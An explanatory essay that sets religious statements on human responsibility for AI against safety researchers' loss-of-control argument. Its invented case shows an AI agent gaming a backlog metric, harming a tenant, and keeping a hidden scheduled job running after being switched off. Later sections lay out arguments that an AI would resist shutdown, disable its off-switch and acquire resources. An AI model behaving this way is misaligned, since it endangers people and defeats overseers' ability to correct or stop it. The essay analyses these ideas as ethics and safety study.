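# Human moral responsibility in religious AI ethics and the argument that people could lose control of AI

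## What is the disagreement about?

Since 2019, the Catholic Church and other religious bodies have said in published documents that artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool and that human beings remain morally responsible for it. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how people can prevent it, argue that AI systems may act against their makers' intentions and that people could lose the ability to stop them. The two views seem to contradict each other because tools do not usually behave like that.

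### One case and two comments

An invented case shows the difficulty. A company that manages rental flats has 400 overdue repair requests. On Monday it gives an AI agent (for now, a program that can carry out a long job without a person directing each step) access to its repair software and email, and tells it to clear the backlog by Friday. The software automatically closes a request if the tenant does not confirm within an hour that the fault is still there. The agent starts sending tenants messages at three in the morning asking them to confirm. Hardly anyone answers, so the backlog shrinks fast. One of the requests closed this way is about a smell of gas, and by Wednesday night the tenant is in hospital. A manager notices on Thursday at noon and switches the agent off. The messages continue until the evening because the agent had set up a scheduled job on another server, which nobody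 at the company knew about.

Suppose a company's AI does something nobody asked it to do, and two people read about it in the newspaper. One says the company is responsible, while the other says the company was not in control.

Both can be right, even though they seem to disagree. The first is talking about who must answer for the injury, meaning who owes the tenant an explanation and compensation, and who can fairly be blamed. The second is describing the company's situation on Tuesday night, when no one there knew what the agent was doing, and on Thursday afternoon, when they knew but could not stop it. Similarly, a driver who skips the brake service for three years and then cannot stop on a hill has no control over the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he failed to have the brakes serviced.

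The claims that the company was responsible and that it was not in control contradict each other only if people are responsible only for what they control at the moment it happens. Both newspaper readers may be assuming this, in which case they do disagree. The first will reason that the company is responsible, so it must have been in control, and the agent must simply have done what the company told it to do. The second will reason that the company was not in control, so the blame falls on the machine or on nobody. If control at some earlier time is enough for responsibility, both claims can be true, because the company chose the deadline, chose to connect the agent to its email, and could have tested it on ten requests before giving it 400.

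The two readers could also disagree about a question of fact that doesn't involve responsibility. The first might hold that a machine pursues only the goals people set for it, and the second might deny this. Moral philosophy cannot settle that dispute because it is about how software behaves.

### The terms

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "agent." *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, describes a *moral agent* as a subject of moral responsibility who decides freely and accepts the consequences. In other words, a moral agent can choose, judge right and wrong, and deserve praise or blame. An accountant who falsifies an invoice is a moral agent, but a spreadsheet that produces an equally false invoice because of a wrong formula is not.

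Engineers use the word "agent" much as chemists do when they speak of a bleaching agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the most capable AI systems, defines an *AI agent* as a system that can adapt as it works through complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A program that compares fares, fills in the booking forms and pays for the trip is an AI agent. The definition doesn't mention conscience, freedom or blame, so someone can call the repair program an agent without taking a position on whether it can be blamed.

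*Autonomy* also has two meanings. Philosophers use it to mean self-rule, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. A patient who refuses an operation because of her convictions exercises this kind of autonomy. Engineers mean that a system can get through many steps with little guidance, so a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat and drives back to its charger has some autonomy. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* uses the word in both senses, describing AI as technology that makes certain choices autonomously and later treating the autonomy of persons as a gift from God that increases their responsibility. When an engineer reports that AI systems are becoming more autonomous, usually meaning that they need fewer instructions, a theologian could easily understand this as a claim that they are turning into persons.

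*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The behaviour it had learned fitted the training perfectly but wasn't what anyone wanted. The repair case goes wrong for a different reason. "Clear the backlog" was a poor stand-in for "get the flats repaired", and the agent did very well on the stand-in.

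Misalignment is a tendency, so one message sent to the wrong address because of a typing error would not count. It is also always relative to somebody's intentions. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these groups can want different things. If the company's managers had privately been content to close requests without repairing anything, the agent would have matched their wishes while conflicting with everyone else's.

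*Loss of control* is the least settled of these terms. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term much more broadly, to any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and reports a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research. The lowest level, "deviation", covers harm short of national consequences. The next level covers severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and the highest covers damage that is both extreme and permanent.

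The repair case is at the bottom of that scale. It meets the looser definition because the company could not steer what was happening for some hours. It does not meet the stricter one because someone found the scheduled job on Thursday evening and deleted it. A hypothetical system that copies itself to computers around the world faster than anyone can delete the copies would be at the top. Safety researchers mean the strict sense when they warn of catastrophe, and they disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider such outcomes implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible.

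*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of this literature discusses how people might lose control without first establishing what control is. It ties control to setting goals and achieving them. On that view, the company lost some control when it set out to get flats repaired and got closed requests instead. The proposal also implies that people can lose control to systems far below *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. This usefully makes the idea less exotic, but it also counts many ordinary mishaps as losses of control, so the term no longer distinguishes a letting company's repair problems from a catastrophe.

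People can lose control of AI even if no system resists them. Bengio and colleagues use the term *passive* loss of control for cases where people rely on AI so widely for decisions that their own control wears away. For example, a hospital might let software rank its patients for so many years that no one on the staff could still do it. In *active* loss of control, systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human control. When researchers call even this kind of loss "unintentional", they mean that people did not intend it, as a footnote in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes explicit. They are not attributing any intention to the machine. People could also cause the loss deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that someone chooses to release a highly independent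 system, in which case it would be easy to find a person to blame.

*Human oversight* is the ability of informed people to monitor a system while it runs, and to correct or override it. A clerk has oversight of an agent if they watch its messages go out, understand why it is sending them at three in the morning, and can hold them back, but not if they only get a weekly summary. Engineers call a stricter arrangement a *human in the loop*, in which a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. If the company needed someone to read all 400 messages, for example, it would lose much of the benefit of having an agent write them.

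*Shutdown* means stopping a system at will, which requires that the system can be stopped and does not act to prevent it. On Thursday the manager had a switch and the agent did not resist, but the switch did not stop the job on the other server. *Regulating AI Agents* describes further weaknesses of emergency measures. A kill-switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has foreseen and specified those events, and probably nobody would have written a rule about polite emails at night. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, needs a safe state to return to. The company could reopen every request as it stood on Monday, but the tenant would still be in hospital.

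### The documents and their authority

The religious texts differ a good deal in how much authority they have, and over whom. The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary pledge. According to its page *The Call*, the Pontifical Academy for Life (a Vatican body), Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and an Italian ministry signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020. One of its six principles is that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The Rome Call's *Join Us* page asks organisations to make concrete commitments and report on what they have done, but lists no penalty for those who fall short. The pledge commits its signatories but is not church teaching, even though a Vatican academy helped to launch it.

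*Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, is church teaching, though not of the highest rank. The heads of both departments signed it and Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, as Catholic News Service reported in *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. *AI and the Vatican* notes that it differs from the doctrinal department's usual documents of recent decades, which were often meant to correct errors or reaffirm challenged truths. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI.

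*Magnifica Humanitas* ranks higher than the 2025 departmental note because it is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and it was published ten days later. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026), in his commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that issuing an encyclical gives the subject the full weight of papal social teaching, and that people will come to read the 2025 note as groundwork for it. If the two texts ever conflict, a Catholic has reason to follow the encyclical.

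This Catholic ranking does not cover denominational statements, meaning those issued by Protestant church bodies or their agencies. The public-policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention issued one on AI in 2019. Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so such a statement has only persuasive authority over them.

These ranks don't help with questions of fact. A pope may have great authority on who bears guilt but no special knowledge of what a trained program will do in a situation its makers never tested. The safety literature has no such ranks. Its nearest thing to a common text is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its authority depends on the evidence behind it, and it goes out of date quickly.

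### Three possible answers

The two views may conflict, most likely over the factual claim about goals. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. The agent that ran past the coin looks like a counterexample, unless the word "ultimately" allows for such cases. In the same paragraph, the Vatican also warns that people's control over such systems may diminish, so a simple conflict is less likely than the slogan "AI is a tool" would suggest. The views would also conflict if the safety argument applied only to machines that are moral agents, since the Vatican denies that any machine is one.

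The two views may also concern different things, as the newspaper readers' comments did before anyone added a further claim. Religious writers would be saying who is responsible for a machine, and safety researchers would be predicting what it may do. This answer avoids a conflict, but it may be incomplete. If it were complete, the religious principle would apply equally to a pocket calculator and to a system that nobody can switch off, and it would not help a company decide which to build.

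The remaining answer is that the religious principle supports what safety researchers ask for. If the company must answer for what its agent does, it has a reason to watch the agent, to make sure it can stop it, and to avoid any system it could not stop. This is compatible with the previous answer, since a claim about duty and a claim about danger can concern different things and together give a reason to act. But the step from responsibility to restraint needs an argument, because the company could buy insurance, accept all the blame in advance, pay the tenant generously and still run the agent at night with nobody watching. It would then have taken responsibility in one ordinary sense. The principle supports the safety demands only if responsibility includes a duty to prevent the harm as well as to pay for it.

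## What do religious documents say about responsibility for AI, and why?

The main religious texts on AI since 2019 all leave moral responsibility with humans, but they give different reasons and set different requirements. The letting company could satisfy one text by naming someone to take the blame for its repair agent, but to satisfy another it would also need to have monitored the agent.

### Short statements, 2019 to 2024

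Southern Baptists were among the first religious groups to address responsibility for AI. In April 2019 their public-policy agency, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), published an evangelical statement on AI in twelve articles. In the third article, the signers deny that people "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any present or future form of AI.

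The Baptists' phrase "can or should" covers two claims: people cannot give their moral responsibility away, and they should not try. The second claim matters even if the first is true, because a person can be responsible and still behave as if she were not. Suppose the company's manager writes to the tenant in hospital that "the system closed your request". On the Baptists' view, he is exactly as responsible after sending this as he was before, and he has also done something wrong by trying to hand his responsibility over. Together the two claims make up the *non-transfer rule*: people must not hand their moral responsibility to a machine or hide behind one.

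The signers' reason is divine judgement. "Only humanity will be judged by God", they write, and God will judge people for what their tools do as well as for their own actions. This standard is demanding because the article does not distinguish between harm that a tool's makers foresaw and harm they did not. In the first article, which Christianity Today (2019) quoted at length, the signers add that nobody should assign technology human worth, dignity or moral agency.

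The Rome Call followed ten months later and bases its argument on human rights rather than on God. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (Rome Call, 2022), a press release from the day of the ceremony, lists who signed for the five original signatories, including Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Pontifical Academy for Life and Brad Smith for Microsoft. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Facebook, Google and Amazon were not among the signatories.

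The Rome Call's principle of responsibility has two wordings. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency". The better-known version, under the heading "Accountability" in the short list on the Call's website, is "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does".

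The longer text and the famous short version set different requirements. The longer text sets out how developers should work, but a careful team could follow it and still leave the tenant with nobody to complain to. The short version requires that someone always be answerable for the machine, which a company could satisfy by appointing a legal director who has never seen the software. Both requirements are desirable, and the signatories presumably want both, but quoting only the short version omits the requirement to take care.

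Neither wording depends on a theory of the soul, so Microsoft can sign the document without taking a view on theology. The signatories quote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on human reason and conscience, and describe AI technologies as things that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". They also ask whether automation calls for stronger responsibilities than people have had so far. They suggest a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that makes decisions about them.

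Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. The Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023) records some of their remarks. Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, said that Judaism requires a blessing on human inventiveness, including AI, but that without moral guidance there is "an existential danger" to humanity. Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the United Arab Emirates' council for religious rulings, said that Islam encourages the search for knowledge, and that under religions and laws, inventions should preserve human dignity and protect life. In these remarks, neither man discussed who is responsible when a machine does harm.

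When Pope Francis received the signatories, he took the example of asylum seekers and called it "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (Vatican, 2023). This is stricter than the non-transfer rule, because an official who let the algorithm decide and then accepted all the blame would have kept his responsibility but still done what Francis ruled out. At the same event, Brad Smith said that people must ensure AI "remains a tool created by humanity for humanity". He seems to have thought that AI, unlike a hammer, might not remain a tool without that effort.

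In July 2024, leaders of eleven religions met in Hiroshima, where sixteen new signatories joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The traditions present included Buddhism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) argues that the Call represents most people on the planet, because 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religion and leaders representing all major religions have now signed. But a signature shows only that one leader found the text acceptable, not that believers have heard of it or that the leader accepts the other signatories' reasons. For example, a Buddhist abbot and a cardinal can agree that somebody must be responsible for what a machine does while disagreeing about whether God made the human soul.

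The speakers at these events mainly shared an interest in design. The Vatican reported from Hiroshima that Paglia called AI "a great tool" which people must guide toward the good from the moment they design it. According to Omnes, bin Bayyah wanted systems that are "not merely advanced, but also morally correct". The Call's promoters use the word "algorethics" for ethics that engineers build into a system from the start. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan ethicist who gave the main speech in 2023, wanted a language that translates moral values into something a machine can compute. But he ruled out making machines into moral agents, saying that in the relationship between humans and machines "the true expert and bearer of values is man."

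The clearest non-Catholic text from these years is again Southern Baptist. In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which the Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) describes as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. (The 2019 statement came from an agency, not the meeting itself.) The delegates declare that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God, bear the moral responsibility" for developing and using these tools. They support this with references to Genesis and Romans, where a Catholic author would usually add a theory of freedom and conscience. They also concede that tools shape the people who use them, including how they understand God.

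### The Vatican's longer explanation

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document, sets out that theory in paragraph 39. It starts from the fact that people design AI systems and decide what to use them for. It says that people are moral agents in the true sense and machines are not. A footnote cites the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which says a person who acts deliberately is "the father of his acts". In this view, an act belongs to the person whose free choice produced it.

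Freedom alone is not enough for moral responsibility, and most of the paragraph is about conscience. The Vatican describes conscience as a person's ability to recognise a call to do good and avoid evil, and to work out with prudence what good is possible in her situation. This takes more than a list of rules, which a programmer could type in. A caretaker whose rules tell him to deal with the oldest requests first has to use this kind of judgement when someone reports a smell of gas.

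The Vatican concludes in paragraph 44 that because "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents, not artificial ones", people need to establish who is responsible for the processes involved in AI, particularly where the systems can learn. It admits that this is difficult, because engineers often cannot trace how a deep neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples) reached a result, and harm may become visible only much later. It still wants "ultimate responsibility" to rest with the human decision-makers, and it wants accountability at every stage of the process.

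Paragraph 46 extends this to users. Those who give a task to an AI system and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The letting company therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that another firm built the agent. That firm is also responsible, since the Vatican says that responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee such systems. The Vatican gives no method for dividing responsibility among all these people.

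In paragraph 111 of the note, the Vatican quotes the Russian Orthodox philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". He thought that people who blame machines for their problems humiliate themselves, whatever the effect on the victim, because they give up something that belongs to their dignity. On this view, a manager who writes to a tenant that "the system closed your request" diminishes himself, even if the tenant never reads the letter.

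The reasons in *Magnifica Humanitas* have more to do with the people affected by a decision. In paragraph 103, Leo XIV writes about algorithms that select who is worthy of something and who isn't, "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". A rejected applicant then has nobody to argue with, and the decision looks neutral because it came from a computer. Berdyaev's reason would apply even to a man alone on an island with a machine to blame. Leo's applies only when a decision affects other people, so a company can learn more from it than from Berdyaev's about what it owes to whom.

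In paragraph 105, Leo says people must define responsibility clearly "at every stage", from those who design and develop a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. He describes accountability as being able to identify who must account for decisions, justify them, monitor them, challenge them when necessary, and remedy any harm. An insured company that ran its agent unwatched and paid the tenant afterwards would have remedied the harm but perhaps done none of the other things. Monitoring, in particular, has to happen while the decision can still be corrected.

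Paragraph 47 of the earlier note makes a similar point. Borrowing a phrase from Francis, the Vatican describes responsibility as care for others, "which is more than simply accounting for results achieved". These two passages are the best textual evidence that the Catholic authors mean a duty to prevent harm as well as to answer for it. The famous sentence in the Rome Call doesn't show this on its own.

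### The argument from freedom and conscience

The Catholic texts together contain an argument that neither sets out as a list. It runs roughly as follows.

1. To be morally responsible for an act, one must be able to choose it freely, judge it by conscience and accept its consequences.
2. Machines cannot do this.
3. So machines are not morally responsible for anything.
4. People design machines, decide what they are for and delegate tasks to them.
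5. So people are morally responsible for what is done with machines.

The opening premise fits how people treat one another, since they don't blame a sleepwalker or a two-year-old the way they blame an adult who was awake. "Accepting the consequences" is a little less clear, because the repair agent could easily write the tenant a graceful apology. The Vatican must mean that whoever accepts the consequences can regret what happened, lose something by it and decide to behave differently.

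The second premise is harder to establish, and Leo's support for it in paragraph 99 is mixed. He writes that AI systems do not have experiences or bodies, feel joy or pain, or grow through relationships. "Nor do they have a moral conscience", he adds, since they do not judge good and evil. He also writes that what engineers call learning is statistical adaptation to data and feedback, whereas a person grows through choices, mistakes and forgiveness. Much of this is plausible, but the lack of a body cannot be decisive, because Catholic doctrine holds that angels have no bodies yet are free, and that some of them sinned.

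The premise actually rests on a belief about the soul. In paragraph 17 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican attributes the freedom of the will to the soul. In a footnote, it considers an artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a human being in every field, and says that even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature". Someone who believes that freedom requires a soul, and that engineers cannot make souls, can conclude that no machine will ever be free. Someone who doesn't believe this can still accept the premise for the repair agent, but would have to reconsider it for each new kind of system. The Vatican is sometimes similarly cautious, as in paragraph 32, where it says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The Southern Baptists' denial applies to all future systems as well.

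However the premise is read, it doesn't by itself show that people are responsible for what machines do. Lightning is not morally responsible for burning down a barn, and it doesn't follow that somebody else is. Likewise, if machines are not responsible, it could be that nobody is. The conclusion needs the fourth step, that people make the machines and give them the work. In the gas case that step is easy to defend, because someone chose the deadline and someone connected the email. It becomes harder to defend as more people contribute and as the result gets further from anything they had in mind. By then the argument is no longer about the soul but about ordinary questions of who knew what and who should have checked.

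### Can a machine be accountable without being responsible?

The strongest philosophical objection to this view predates all of these documents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) agree that machines are not morally responsible, but argue that something can be a moral agent without being responsible.

They ask for much less. In their account, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to its surroundings and acts on them; autonomous, meaning only that it can change its own state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it behaves. They count such an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, and they say nothing about feelings, free will or a mind.

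Whether something meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer considers. A programmer reading the code may see a procedure following fixed rules, while a user who sees only the outputs may see the same program as learning. Floridi and Sanders think it makes no sense to ask whether anything, including a human being, is an agent without first specifying the level of abstraction.

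Floridi and Sanders use a search-and-rescue dog as one example. The dog, not its trainer, saves a life, which is morally good. But the dog treats the search as a game, and no one thinks it deserves moral praise the way a volunteer does. Floridi and Sanders conclude that the dog is a moral agent without moral responsibility. They call such an agent *accountable*, meaning that one can correctly identify the dog, or a program, as the source of what happened and treat it accordingly. For a program, that means correcting, disconnecting or deleting it.

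The repair agent probably qualifies. It acted on its surroundings, it worked for days without prompting, and if it chose three in the morning because earlier messages had brought too many replies, it adapted. So it was accountable, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, for closing the gas request, and the company was right to switch it off. This view is attractive because the investigation can stop at the agent if it has to. In a large system, with hundreds of programmers and several companies, the search for a guilty individual may never end, or may settle on somebody who did little wrong. Floridi and Sanders think people should be ready to accept that the source of an evil is sometimes not a human being.

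None of the religious documents discusses Floridi and Sanders's article, but they contain material for a reply. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "moral agent". The Vatican defines a moral agent as a subject of moral responsibility, while Floridi and Sanders define it as a source of good or evil with certain abilities, so a machine can meet their definition without meeting the Vatican's. The Vatican could also grant that the machine caused the harm, since the word "full" in "full moral causality" seems to leave room for that.

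The same is true of "accountable", and here the religious side has the stronger argument. When Leo asks who must account for a decision, he wants somebody to explain it, defend it, monitor it and correct it. A deleted program has done none of this, so the tenant would have good reason to be annoyed if the company told her that it had held the program accountable for her injury by deleting it. People also inspect, repair and scrap lifts, which cannot adapt, and nobody calls this holding the lift accountable. If accountability only means being fixed or thrown away, it is hard to see what the moral vocabulary adds.

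Floridi and Sanders can answer that they are not excusing anybody. A program can be the source of a harm while a person is also to blame for it, just as an owner can be to blame when a dog bites someone. That is a fair answer, but it makes their proposal less radical than it looked, because the company still has to investigate its own people.

Part of the objection still holds, because the argument from freedom and conscience doesn't establish its claim that some human being is responsible in the difficult cases. The Rome Call's short sentence is more useful here than the long explanations, provided one reads "there must always be someone" as an instruction. A ship's captain answers for the ship because he accepted the post, and nobody has to trace each fault to him first. A company can create such a post before it turns on an AI system. The Rome Call's sentence doesn't settle whether the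 person in that post would also deserve blame for a harm that no one could have foreseen.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "AI is a tool" can stand for several claims, and someone who accepts one can easily believe she has accepted them all. The *moral-agency claim* is that only human beings are moral agents. The *assigned-goals claim* is that AI systems ultimately pursue only the goals people have given them. The phrase often also includes the non-transfer rule, which is an instruction to people rather than a description of machines. The religious texts combine the three differently in their passages on responsibility and on the nature of AI.

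| Text | Moral-agency claim | Non-transfer rule | Assigned-goals claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERLC statement, 2019 | Yes, article 3 | Yes, article 3 | No |
| Rome Call, 2020 | Only hinted at ("in no way human") | Yes, in the short wording | No |
| Southern Baptist Convention resolution, 2023 | Yes | Implied | No |
| Vatican, *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Yes, paragraph 39 | Yes, paragraphs 44, 46 and 111 | Yes, paragraph 45 |
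| Leo XIV, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Yes, paragraph 99 | Yes, paragraphs 103 and 105 | No |

Only *Antiqua et Nova* makes all three claims, and it doesn't derive the one about assigned goals from the other two. It introduces the subject of goals as a further point, with the words "In addition to determining who is responsible". Leo doesn't repeat the assigned-goals claim in his paragraphs on AI, and he remarks in passing that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them.

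The claims are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject another. The moral-agency claim doesn't imply the non-transfer rule because, as the lightning example showed, the fact that a thing cannot bear responsibility doesn't mean that people must. To derive the rule from that claim, one has to add that those who make and use machines must answer to others for the results. The rule could also hold even if machines were moral agents. An employer who orders his bookkeeper to falsify the accounts cannot transfer his guilt to her, although she is a moral agent and now has some guilt of her own. So a person who believes that future machines might deserve blame can still accept the rule.

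The claim that machines are not moral agents also does not establish where their goals come from. Bacteria have no conscience, yet they become resistant to antibiotics although no doctor wanted them to. It follows that a machine pursues only the goals we assign it only if pursuing any others requires free will. That premise may seem obvious to a reader who thinks of a goal as something a person consciously adopts, but safety researchers usually mean roughly the result that a system's behaviour keeps tending toward. In that sense, the game-playing agent that ran past the coin had a goal. Pursuing assigned goals does not rule out moral agency either, since a soldier under orders pursues other people's goals and remains a moral agent.

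The texts don't base the non-transfer rule, that people answer for what machines do, on the assigned-goals claim, that machines only do what people want. I expect most of the confusion in practice to arise here, because the claim sounds like a reason for the rule. But the rule doesn't need the claim. If a dog bites the postman, its owner has to answer for it, even though nobody assigned the dog that goal. The claim isn't sufficient for the rule either. A chemistry teacher who sets an essay on explosives has assigned a goal, but whether he must answer for a pupil who then makes explosives at home depends on what he should have foreseen.

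Evidence that AI systems pursue goals nobody assigned to them would count against a sentence in paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova*, but not against the claim that machines have no conscience or the rule that people may not use machines to avoid responsibility.

### "Not simply a tool"

The religious authors don't all accept the claim that AI is just a tool. In paragraph 59 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person" to distinguish chatbots from the human beings people may mistake them for. Leo also uses the word in a heading that describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance. But he writes in paragraph 92 of the encyclical that "technology is not simply a tool", and he returns to the subject in paragraph 104.

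Paragraph 92 is about what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal and social questions. Leo argues that once people judge everything by a technology's standards, the technology begins to determine what matters and what they can throw away. For example, a landlord might buy software to count closed requests and, after a year, think of a good caretaker as one who closes many requests. The software has begun to shape his standards, even though it has always followed his instructions.

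In paragraph 104, Leo denies that AI is morally neutral. He writes that every technical tool embodies choices "through what it measures, ignores and optimizes". The repair software is a fair example. It measured whether tenants confirmed within an hour and ignored whether the fault was still there. It was therefore bound to work against anyone who was asleep, ill or slow with a phone, even before the company connected an AI agent to it. Leo concludes that if people design or use a system in a way that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes them without appeal, it is no longer merely a tool "to be used well", because the wrong is already in its criteria.

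The Baptists had made a related point in 2019, denying "that the use of AI is morally neutral", according to the ERLC's *What just happened?*, a summary of the articles. Leo applies the point to an earlier stage, the design. This matters for responsibility because someone whose product had the fault built in can't argue that the customer chose to misuse it, as a maker of kitchen knives can. In paragraph 111 Leo therefore tells developers that they bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility", since every design choice reflects a vision of humanity.

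In paragraph 104, people put the priorities into the machine, deliberately or through prejudice and carelessness, and in paragraph 92, people let a technology set their standards. Neither paragraph describes a system that ends up with a goal nobody chose, as the agent in the coin game did. Safety researchers would therefore be reading too much into these lines if they quoted them as a papal admission that AI can turn against its makers.

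## Does the loss-of-control argument need AI to be a moral agent?

Someone who believes that no machine has a conscience or free will may think this answers the safety researchers' loss-of-control argument, because a thing without a will can hardly turn against anybody. Whether it succeeds as an answer depends on what the argument assumes about machines. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers train AI systems to achieve goals.
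2. The goals a system learns may differ from those its developers intended.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to keep running and to gain resources.
4. A capable enough system could act on that reason.
5. People might then be unable to stop it.

### Chess robots and coffee

The step about running and resources is the least obvious, and its classic statement comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers were very careful, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), it would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro later explained in *The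 Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should keep itself on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that adults had stood up in his lectures, red in the face, to object.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence, by which he meant roughly the capacity to find means to an end, could be combined with almost any final goal. He also argued that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, would help achieve nearly all final goals.

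The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* retells a more everyday example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch a cup of coffee disables its own off-switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot isn't afraid of death. Like a locked kitchen door, the switch could stop it from completing its task.

In the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it excludes lesser mishaps. A coffee robot with a disabled off switch doesn't yet meet the definition if somebody can walk up to it and take out its battery.

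Experts can disagree as widely as they do about such scenarios without disagreeing about machine minds, because each of the last four premises is uncertain and the uncertainties multiply. Suppose one expert gives even odds to each of the four, assuming the earlier ones hold. She arrives at about 6 per cent for the whole chain. A colleague who gives each of them 90 per cent arrives at about 66 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

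### What a chess program wants

If a bishop attacks a chess program's queen, the program moves the queen away or blocks the line. A spectator will naturally say that the program wants to keep its queen, and this is sensible because it predicts the next move fairly well.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, shows how such a "want" can arise. Its makers programmed in the rules, but not the fact that a queen is worth more than a knight. During training, positions with a queen led to wins more often than those without one, so training strengthened whatever in the program produced moves that protected the queen. The program will still sacrifice its queen to force checkmate, because it protects the queen only as a means of winning.

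The loss-of-control argument requires AI to want things only in the sense that a chess program does. The program selects moves that make a certain result more likely, and when the position changes, it selects different moves that serve the same result. It doesn't have to feel alarm when a bishop threatens its queen. When safety researchers say that a system would "want" to stay on, they mean that staying on would help it reach its goal, as keeping the queen helps a chess program win.

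Ordinary chess programs do nothing to protect their off-switches, as Omohundro's critics could fairly point out, because they consider only moves on the board. Omohundro's robot plans in the world, so its plans can take into account a person reaching for the switch. The argument therefore requires a machine that can predict, in some form, what will happen to its task if a person presses the switch. Engineers can test for that ability without deciding whether the machine experiences anything.

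### Looking for a mind in the premises

The premises use several words that people normally apply to one another, so they could depend on a hidden assumption that AI has consciousness, free will or a conscience. This is easiest to rule out for "goal". The Vatican itself writes in paragraph 30 of *Antiqua et Nova* that AI operates by "performing tasks, achieving goals, or making decisions", and explains in a footnote that it uses such terms figuratively, without meaning to humanise the machine. Safety researchers could use the word in the same way. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal without defying anybody, so learning the wrong goal doesn't require a will either.

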